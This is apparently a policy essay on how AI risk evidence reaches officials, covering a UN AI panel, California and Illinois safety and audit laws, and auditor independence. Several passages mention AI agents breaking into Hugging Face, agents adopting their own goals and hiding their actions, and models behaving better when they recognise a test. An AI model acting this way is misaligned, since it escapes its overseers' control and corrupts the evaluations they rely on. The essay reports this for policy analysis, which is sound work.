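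Elsewhere the report is less careful. It contrasts a 15% relative fall in employment among young Americans in exposed jobs with Danish data showing almost no effect, and treats the difference as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. That could be right, but the American decline might also come partly from remote work or the choice of data, and the panel itself states in its list that research doesn't yet allow a clear conclusion about jobs.

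On biological weapons, the panel writes that studies show AI is "progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for developing and deploying engineered biological agents, though it adds that the extent of the risk is poorly understood. Written tests of knowledge support this claim, but the largest laboratory trial of practical work doesn't, since about as many novices finished the core tasks without AI as with it.

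Some passages also come close to giving policy advice. The panel calls the UN "the foremost global forum" on international risks of this scale, suggests that a UN platform could host talks between developers, governments and scientists, and says that a fund Guterres proposed may help. These may be good ideas, but they would give the UN a larger role, and an American official who already suspects the panel of promoting its parent organisation will find some support in them. Pielke would probably advise the panel to describe the alternatives in equal detail.

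Short news stories can also omit the panel's qualifications. The panel cited one study in which the length of "certain software tasks" that AI could do doubled every four to seven months. *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, said that the complexity of AI's tasks was doubling at that rate and did not mention software.

### Three members and a headline

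At an event in New York on 21 September, during the General Assembly, a reporter from the news agency AFP asked members of the panel about recent warnings, especially Jacob Coxon's. Barral replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful", as New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026) reports. Maria Ressa, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate who chairs the panel with Bengio, said people had long talked about AI's risks as either existential or unimportant, when the truth was "far more nuanced".

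Barral's employer sells AI and would benefit if the public were less afraid of it. A research engineer who left Google DeepMind in July had also said that it might be "too late to avoid" AI wiping out humanity, so the kind of warning Barral was responding to had come from her own company too. But her remark was about how to discuss the danger, and she didn't say how large she thought it was. Ressa had said in July that the risks were too high, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), so she wasn't dismissing the danger either.

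Bengio also disliked the tone of the debate, because "someone else can also shout very loudly", but he put more weight on the dangers than Barral did. He wanted people to discuss openly how severe the risks might be, and to separate what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, since experts disagree about the extrapolations. Barral also wanted to separate the known from the unknown, so the two differed mainly in emphasis. An official who follows Bengio's advice would still spend time on the risk of extinction, but would label it as extrapolation.

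These members weren't speaking for the panel. AFP attributed the criticism to "several experts" and quoted three of the 40 members, including Bengio. Deccan Chronicle ran the same story (*Facts Over Fear*, 2026) under a headline that attributed the warning against apocalyptic rhetoric to the "UN AI Panel". An official who saw only that headline could have told a minister that the UN's scientists had rejected Coxon's claims.

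The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI did make a collective statement that day, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which announced a brief on the Hugging Face break-in. The panel found that stopping the incident was no assurance that people could reliably control AI agents, and said that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". It first blamed neglect of basic cybersecurity, but was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do.

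The brief doesn't predict a severe loss of control, and it reasonably doesn't treat the uncertainty as proof that AI will stay controllable. Its claim about training needs support from outside the incident, because METR and Redwood hadn't examined how training produced the agents' behaviour. The panel says it also drew on wider research.

### What the climate panel does differently

Scientific panels on AI often invite comparison with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN set up in 1988.

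| | AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments' part in choosing experts | Nominate advisers | Appoint the members | Nominate authors, whom a bureau of experts selects |
| Final say over the text | The writers | The members | Governments, for the summary |
| Terms for uncertainty | Ordinary words | Ordinary words | A fixed scale |
| Main reports | January 2025, February 2026 | Every year, plus briefs | Six in 37 years |

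Governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line. They can press for weaker wording, and the negotiations are slow, but a government that has accepted a sentence can't easily deny it later. Governments don't approve the texts of the groups that assess AI. This spares those groups the pressure to weaken their wording, but it also means a minister can praise a report in its foreword and ignore it afterwards.

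The IPCC also gives fixed meanings to the words it uses for probability. "Likely" means a chance of at least 66%, and "very likely" at least 90%. Authors separately state how confident they are, based on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. After their laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues put the chance that AI helped novices at 86%. An IPCC author might write that AI likely helped in that trial, but give the finding low confidence because it came from an analysis chosen after the results were in. An official would learn more from that than from "AI is lowering the threshold" or "the extent is poorly understood".

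This wouldn't work as well for extinction. On the IPCC's scale, the superforecasters' median of 0.38% would be "exceptionally unlikely" and the AI experts' 3% would be "very unlikely", while Geoffrey Hinton's range of 10% to 50% fits neither phrase. A panel could print all three views, as the IPCC sometimes prints alternative interpretations. But many people would read "very unlikely" and stop worrying, although a 3% chance of extinction could justify a lot of effort.

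The AI groups publish faster than the IPCC, whose cycle of five or six years would miss several generations of AI models. The UN's panel published its brief less than four weeks after OpenAI and METR published their reports on the break-in. Yearly reports are still too slow for some facts. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. That is close to METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 at an 80% success rate, but METR nearly doubled that estimate in March. Officials should use the yearly reports for questions whose answers change slowly, such as which kinds of evidence are missing, and look elsewhere for the latest scores.

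### A conference that would seek consensus

Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who helped write the 2026 Safety Report, thinks that producing evidence, summarising it and forming a consensus about what it means are separate tasks. He considers the Safety Report the best available summary, but thinks even a good summary leaves the third task undone. He doesn't want to burden the report's writers with that task as well, so he proposes that NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, take it on.

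NeurIPS has the audience for it, with more than 16,000 attendees in 2024 from many countries and branches of AI. Bommasani believes that scientists would respect a process they could join, and that policymakers would respect the result. He rules out the governments' AI summits because of politics. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety, whereas his predecessor had stressed the full range of AI's risks in 2023. Bommasani wants NeurIPS to start with small trials and adopt the IPCC's practices of extended discussion, fixed terms for uncertainty and published dissent.

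NeurIPS also depends heavily on money from AI companies, whose employees attend in large numbers and help lead it. Bommasani acknowledges this and thinks the conference could manage these conflicts of interest as it does when reviewing papers. That may be too hopeful, because a reviewer can stay away from a colleague's paper, but a large share of the conference has an interest in whether frontier models are judged to need regulation.

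The attendees' expertise is a bigger problem. Most of them know about machine learning, but the disputes over biological weapons and jobs depend mostly on laboratory skills and labour economics. Field's survey suggests that many of them may not know the safety literature well either. AI researchers' answers about extinction also change with the wording of the question. If thousands of them agreed on a probability after a few days of discussion, their agreement would not give officials any new evidence.

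NeurIPS could do more good by asking its members narrower questions, such as whether a benchmark measures what its makers claim or whether a common method of monitoring AI agents works. Their agreement on such questions would be worth counting because many of them could catch an error. Bommasani, who wrote his proposal before the UN created its panel, warned that competing attempts at consensus could fragment opinion. This is another reason for NeurIPS to concentrate on technical questions that the panel has no time for.

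A lack of consensus can mislead people too. A Bloomberg editorial, reprinted in The Korea Times as *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, cites the Safety Report to show that "grim scenarios are far from an expert consensus". This is true, but experts haven't agreed that the scenarios are impossible either. The editorial recommends audits, disclosure and more money for testing, which would make sense under either view.

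### The same people and the same data

Bengio chairs both the Safety Report and the UN's panel. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, who also sit on the panel, were senior advisers to the report. Both groups use the phrase "evidence dilemma". If both issue the same warning, an official should give the second much less weight than she would give an independent confirmation.

Bengio's role as chair matters because he has warned publicly about AI catastrophe for years. The Safety Report's senior advisers included Hinton and Stuart Russell, who share his worry, but also Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who is sceptical of such warnings. That range makes a one-sided report less likely. Readers could judge the report's balance more easily if its writers published the comments they rejected and their reasons, as IPCC authors do.

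Choosing authors more broadly wouldn't give either group better data. Neither can demand records from a company, and the resolution that created the UN's panel contains no provision on access to models. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities may go unnoticed before release. If tests miss those abilities, a report that summarises the tests will usually miss them too.

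The UN panel warns in its report that criminals could use models that anyone can download to generate sophisticated malware. One of its two sources for this claim is Anthropic's account of the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. But those hackers used Claude, which nobody can download, and outsiders could check very little of Anthropic's account. The panel's general point may still be right. A legislator who sees only a numbered reference in a UN report would probably assume that the evidence behind it was independent.

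At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres called for an international framework with credible, independent oversight, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). He also wanted countries to make their assessments comparable and share lessons from serious incidents, which would give the panel better material. The panel's next annual report is due in May 2027. Unless some government makes companies disclose more before then, much of that report will rest on what companies choose to publish.

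## California's search for a standard of evidence, and the turn to auditors

California was the first American state to make the biggest AI developers disclose how they manage catastrophic risks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in September 2024 and asked for better evidence, then signed the disclosure law a year later. In 2026, California and Illinois decided who should check those disclosures.

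### The veto of SB 1047

The bill Newsom rejected, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most expensive models to plan how they would prevent catastrophes and to keep the ability to switch their models off. They would have had to send their plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill would also have required incident reports and a yearly safety audit by an outside auditor, according to the law firm Covington's *California Governor Vetoes AI Safety Bill* (2024).

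In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected to deciding which models to regulate by their cost and the computing power used to build them. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous but would escape the rules, while large ones would face strict rules even when they did something trivial. He agreed that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but wrote that a California law "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

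He didn't say how much evidence would be enough. The bills he praised dealt with "specific, known risks", and he had signed more than a dozen of them in the previous 30 days. A risk usually becomes known in this sense when it hurts somebody. Applied to catastrophes, that standard would mean waiting for one to happen, which he said the state couldn't do.

Newsom sought evidence by working with the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others on a "science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). He also counted on guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body whose work could change after an election. Less than nine months after the veto, the Trump administration renamed and redirected the institute.

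### Lessons from tobacco, oil and the internet

Li led the work with Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Their group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025 (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report takes most of its account of AI's abilities and risks from the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, so an official shouldn't count the two as separate sources on those facts.

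Bommasani and colleagues broadened the definition of evidence beyond harm that has already happened to include simulations, tests in which people try to make a system misbehave, and comparisons with earlier technologies. They point out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous damage. Harm from AI is harder to predict because physicists have a well-tested theory of nuclear explosions, while there is no rigorous science of testing AI, as the group admits.

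One of their historical cases is tobacco. By the mid-1950s several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and one found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. Cigarette companies had found the same link in private research, but paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first federal rule came only in 1966. It required a single mild sentence on each packet, and weak federal regulation then overrode stronger state efforts.

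Oil companies also knew more than they admitted. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute, their trade association, warned of melting ice caps and rising seas, and described a 25% increase in carbon dioxide by 2000 as realistic. Exxon's scientists later predicted global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such predictions speculative. The 1968 forecast was less accurate. If it meant a 25% increase from that year's level, it was too high, because the actual rise was about 14%. Even so, an official who acted on it would have been far closer to the truth than one who waited for the predicted damage to occur.

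The internet's early designers built it for a small group of people who trusted each other. In 1988 a student released a program to count the machines on the network, and within a day it had compromised 5% to 10% of them. By the time the internet became commercial, its insecure design was too widespread to replace. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that rules are easiest to introduce early.

In all three cases the danger was real, which makes early action look wiser than it may be. A fairer sample would include scares that faded. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on strict precautions for experiments that combined DNA from different species. Officials turned the precautions into rules, then relaxed them within a few years as experiments suggested the danger was smaller than feared. That early action did limited harm because officials could undo it.

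The other weakness is that tobacco and oil companies hid the dangers of their products, whereas some AI companies advertise theirs. Bommasani and colleagues don't claim that the motives are the same. Their principle of "trust but verify" still works, because verification would catch exaggeration as well as concealment. Developers know their models best, so officials should listen to them and have someone independent check what they say.

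### What Newsom signed

Newsom approved SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). In *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*, Nolan (2025) identifies the law's two main features as public disclosure of safety protocols and protection for whistleblowers. The expert group had recommended both, but the law omits some of the group's other recommendations.

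| What the expert group favoured | What SB 53 did |
|---|---|
| Publishing safety practices | Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it |
| Protecting whistleblowers | Included |
| Reporting harmful incidents | Developers have 15 days to report, but few kinds of incident count |
| Independent checks of developers' claims | No audit required |
| Legal protection for outside researchers who test models | Left out |

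The last omission matters because companies' terms of service often forbid safety research, and a researcher who does it anyway risks losing access or being sued. More than 350 researchers and advocates had asked for such protection in March 2024, and providing it would have cost the state very little.

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Newsom had vetoed the earlier bill, which used the same figure, partly because it selected models by computing power. The expert group had called such thresholds imperfect but necessary. An imperfect threshold is easier to tolerate when the companies it covers only have to publish some documents.

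The evidence had changed less than the bill. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that signs of danger had grown since the veto. In February 2025 Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards, and Google said that one of its models had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's o3 had also outscored most virologists on a written test. Apart from the virology test, the new evidence came mostly from the developers' own documents, so after a year of asking for science, the state had mainly received more claims from the companies it wanted to check.

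The milder law, SB 53, also had a drawback, because it covered fewer incidents. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours of incidents that merely increased the risk of a catastrophe, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. The break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents might well have qualified under SB 1047, but it didn't under SB 53.

### Evidence before rules, or rules before evidence

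Bommasani and a larger group of researchers returned to the subject in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in July 2025. They want policy to generate evidence as well as use it, for instance by making companies share more about their safety work and protecting researchers who test models.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, are more suspicious of the phrase itself. They value evidence, but argue that requiring too much of it before regulating leads officials to neglect risks that are hard to study. They also argue that industries have often demanded more evidence to delay regulation, and their examples include the same tobacco and oil companies. They think AI regulation should first aim to find out more about the risks, through measures such as model registration, independent assessments and incident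 reports.

The two groups want many of the same things. Both have noticed that if officials wait for evidence before passing a law that requires disclosure, they may never get either, because the best evidence about frontier models is inside the companies.

The disagreement is about how people use the slogan that policy should follow the evidence. An official who repeats it may want to learn something or may want to be left alone, and the slogan itself doesn't show which. Newsom's conduct offers some evidence for both. If he had only wanted an excuse, he probably would not have commissioned a study and then signed a law that adopted much of it. But he never named a finding that would have changed his mind, and the yearly audits in SB 1047 had been dropped by the time he signed the later law.

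Casper and colleagues' argument also has a limit, because not everyone who asks for more research is stalling, even if tobacco companies were. The laboratory trial of AI and novice biologists showed that experts had badly overestimated what novices could do, with or without AI, and nobody would have known this if officials had treated the question as settled. The argument supports rules that produce information much more strongly than rules that stop a company from releasing something.

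### A reporting duty, an audit and a halt

Officials can avoid much of this argument by asking for different amounts of evidence for different measures. Suppose a threat would do $100 billion of damage if it were real. Each measure below would prevent some of that damage and would cost the same whether or not the threat is real. A measure is worthwhile if the chance that the threat is real exceeds the measure's cost divided by the damage it would prevent.

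| Measure | Cost | Damage prevented if the threat is real | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report incidents | $0.1 billion | $5 billion | 2% |
| Yearly audit | $1 billion | $10 billion | 10% |
| Three-month halt to release | $10 billion | $40 billion | 25% |
| Indefinite halt | $40 billion | $80 billion | 50% |

With these invented numbers, an official who thinks the threat is 5% likely to be real can justify only the reporting duty. If a good checker confirms the threat and raises her estimate to 30%, as in the first section's example, she can also justify the audit and the three-month halt. A second independent confirmation would raise it to 77%, enough to justify the indefinite halt.

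Even then, the indefinite halt is only slightly better than the short one, with an expected benefit of 0.77 × 80 − 40, or about $22 billion, compared with 0.77 × 40 − 10, or about $21 billion. If the probability that the threat is real is below 75%, the short halt is better, because it costs much less if the threat isn't real. A legislature that can renew a measure every three months therefore needs less evidence to start it than one that must choose between a permanent ban and nothing.

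An official could order a delay on weaker evidence for a downloadable model than for one its developer could later withdraw, because the delay would prevent more damage if the threat is real.

The table leaves out a benefit of the cheap measures, which is that the official could use a year of incident reports to judge whether 5% was a sensible place to start.

### Illinois requires an audit

On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the law firm Skadden, describes it as similar to California's and New York's laws, except that large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. California took a different approach in September with SB 813, which sets up a way for the state to recognise good auditors.

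| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| Must developers have an audit? | Yes, if they build frontier models and had revenue above $500 million the year before | No |
| Who may audit? | A competent third party, if neither side has a financial interest in the other | Anyone, but the state will designate those who meet its criteria |
| What do auditors see? | Everything reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | Whatever the client agrees to show them |
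| Who pays? | The developer, but not according to the result | The client, but not according to the result |
| Who is liable? | The developer, for up to $1 million at first and $3 million for each later violation | Nobody merely for missing a standard, but courts can take an audit into account |
| When does it start? | Audits from 1 January 2028 | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |

Illinois requires audits but has no system for approving auditors. A developer could meet that requirement by hiring an auditor from the list California will approve, although California itself doesn't require anyone to hire one. This would protect the public more than either law does alone.

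The Illinois auditor mostly checks whether a company keeps its own promises. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover subjects such as the level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous, but the company sets that level. According to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the audits confirm that companies comply with "their own standards".

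A company with low standards can therefore pass easily, while one that promised a lot might fail. Companies can also be fined for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. Publishing the frameworks offers some protection against this, because anyone can compare them and companies must explain any material changes.

The same part of the Act forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. This provision may prove more useful to officials. The auditor has to report on compliance with the whole part, and one who took this seriously would have to compare what a company says publicly about its models' dangers with what its staff have found, and object to inflated warnings as well as false reassurances. The auditor might be able to challenge a claim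 about what a model did in a test, but probably not a forecast such as Evan Hubinger's 10%, because nobody could show that it was unreasonable.

The Act's text confines the audit to this one part, although Levi and colleagues say it covers all the Act's obligations. The audit leaves out the separate duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, so an auditor may never check whether a company reported what it should have. The shorter deadline also does little to close the gap in California's law, because in Illinois, too, most incidents count only if they cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. A model deceiving its developer can count without any injury, but not in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. Lawyers could argue for a long time about whether a hacking test is designed to do that.

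Auditors get better access than most outsiders have had. They can read the unredacted versions of everything the company publishes, and the company can't withhold other material they reasonably need. But the company can make them read the material on its premises and forbid them to take notes or make copies. The auditors write a report that describes their methods, any conflicts of interest and important failures to comply. The company has 30 days to publish a redacted copy.

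State officials get a redacted copy as well. The company has to explain what kind of redactions it made and why, but the Illinois Act doesn't clearly give the attorney general a right to see the redacted text. This is strange, because only the attorney general can sue over a violation. The fines are also small. A first fine of $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that could receive one.

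New York's legislators had earlier passed a similar measure, but the state's law does not require an audit today. Illinois's audit requirement does not take effect for another year. Congress could override it before then, as federal tobacco rules overrode state ones. If a federal law required equivalent audits, Illinois's law already allows companies to follow the federal requirement instead.

### How SB 813 became voluntary

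The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a quite different original version of the bill, under which private bodies would certify AI models and developers would have civil immunity for harm caused by certified models. Such a certificate would have been worth a lot of money, and companies would have paid most readily for one from the least demanding certifier.

A later version replaced this idea with a state commission that would set minimum and advanced standards, according to a California State Assembly analysis. On 24 August 2026, BSA, a trade group for software companies, welcomed amendments that removed the commission and made clear that audits were voluntary, but it still thought the bill premature. Newsom signed the bill on 9 September.

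Under the law's remaining provisions, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending those that have conflicts of interest or do poor work. Developers have some reason to pay for an audit because it can be evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, though it can't settle the case.

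Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, presented it in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* as putting one of the expert group's main recommendations into law. This is only partly right, because Bommasani and colleagues valued outside assessors for having no commercial ties to developers and distinguished them from contractors whom developers hire. An organisation that a developer chooses and pays looks more like a contractor, whatever the state calls it.

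The same day, Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The law also sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) put the cost of an earlier version of the bill at $5 million to $10 million a year. That version would also have let the public report auditors' misconduct, an inexpensive way to find out about bad auditors.

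### The White House accord and evaluators on site

In September 2026, without waiting for 2028, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that calls for internal and external auditors to assess safety. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) stresses that the accord is voluntary and that Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

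A signatory that skipped its audit would face some embarrassment but no fine. The accord could still be useful if it got auditors working before Illinois requires audits, because nobody has much practice at auditing a frontier developer. It also covers companies that have so far disclosed little about their incidents. But a company's signature isn't evidence that anyone has checked its models.

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to embed outside evaluators in their companies, whose main advantage over a yearly auditor would be timing. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff looked at suspicious activity and let their test continue. An auditor might have read about that decision months later, but an embedded evaluator could have objected at the time if she understood what the agents were doing.

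Illinois will make companies publish at least a redacted version of their auditor's findings, but an embedded evaluator can publish only what her agreement allows. METR's public report on Anthropic's research, for example, had to leave out most of its best evidence. A company can also withdraw a voluntary promise, which may discourage an evaluator from being difficult.

Banking has a stronger version of the same idea. Federal examiners work full-time inside the largest American banks, and a bank can't remove examiners it dislikes, because they work for the regulator. Yet a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks they watched. People who share an office for years tend to start thinking alike, so AI evaluators would need to move between companies regularly.

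### When the client pays the auditor

Both state laws let a developer choose and pay its own auditor. Critics of such arrangements usually cite the credit-rating agencies, which judged how likely borrowers were to repay their debts. Before 2008, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid an agency to rate them. A bank could show the same deal to several agencies and hire whichever would rate it highest.

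The commission that Congress set up to investigate the financial crisis found that the rating agency Moody's gave its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of those it gave that rating in 2006.

Illinois and California have banned the crudest form of this arrangement, a fee that depends on the result. But a developer can still ask several auditors how they would approach the job and pick the most lenient, or replace a strict one the following year. Auditors may be even more tempted to please their clients than the rating agencies were, because so few companies build frontier models that an auditor who loses one client might lose a large part of its income.

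The rating agencies also relied on models in which a nationwide fall in house prices was very unlikely, and an analyst with no conflict of interest who used the same models would have made much the same mistake. AI auditors will also use immature methods. If an AI model can recognise a test and behave better during it, even a fully independent auditor may give it a clean report.

Companies pay the firms that audit their accounts, and investors mostly rely on the results. Since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, a public board has inspected the auditors of American listed companies, and shareholders can sue a firm that missed a fraud. Illinois has not created an inspector for AI auditors, and its fines apply only to developers. A careless auditor might still face a claim under other laws, but nobody has tested this.

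The best evidence on how to fix the problem comes from an experiment on pollution audits that the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues ran in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally hired their own auditors, who reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. The true share was 59%. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent someone to repeat a sample of their measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to pass a reading that should have failed, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution.

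The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Chimney emissions are also easier to re-measure than AI test results are to reproduce. Still, a government institute such as AISI could rerun some of the tests an AI auditor relied on, without telling the auditor in advance which ones.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, supports requiring audits for all frontier developers, the Associated Press reports. A company could then no longer avoid scrutiny by dropping audits, but it could still choose a lenient auditor. Some members of Congress want continuous independent evaluation, and Amodei has suggested that the government license the evaluators, which would help only if the government were willing to revoke licences.

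After the financial crisis, the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to deals, so that banks couldn't choose their own. The final law required a study instead, and regulators never set up the system. The agencies had argued against it, and their clients had little reason to want it.

Illinois could do this for AI more easily, because the industry is still small and the state already plans to charge large developers for the cost of running the Act. It could add the cost of the audits to that fee and assign the auditors itself. The companies would pay about as much as before but would no longer choose their auditors. The state would then need a way to tell good auditors from bad ones, a problem California's agency has until January 2028 to work out.
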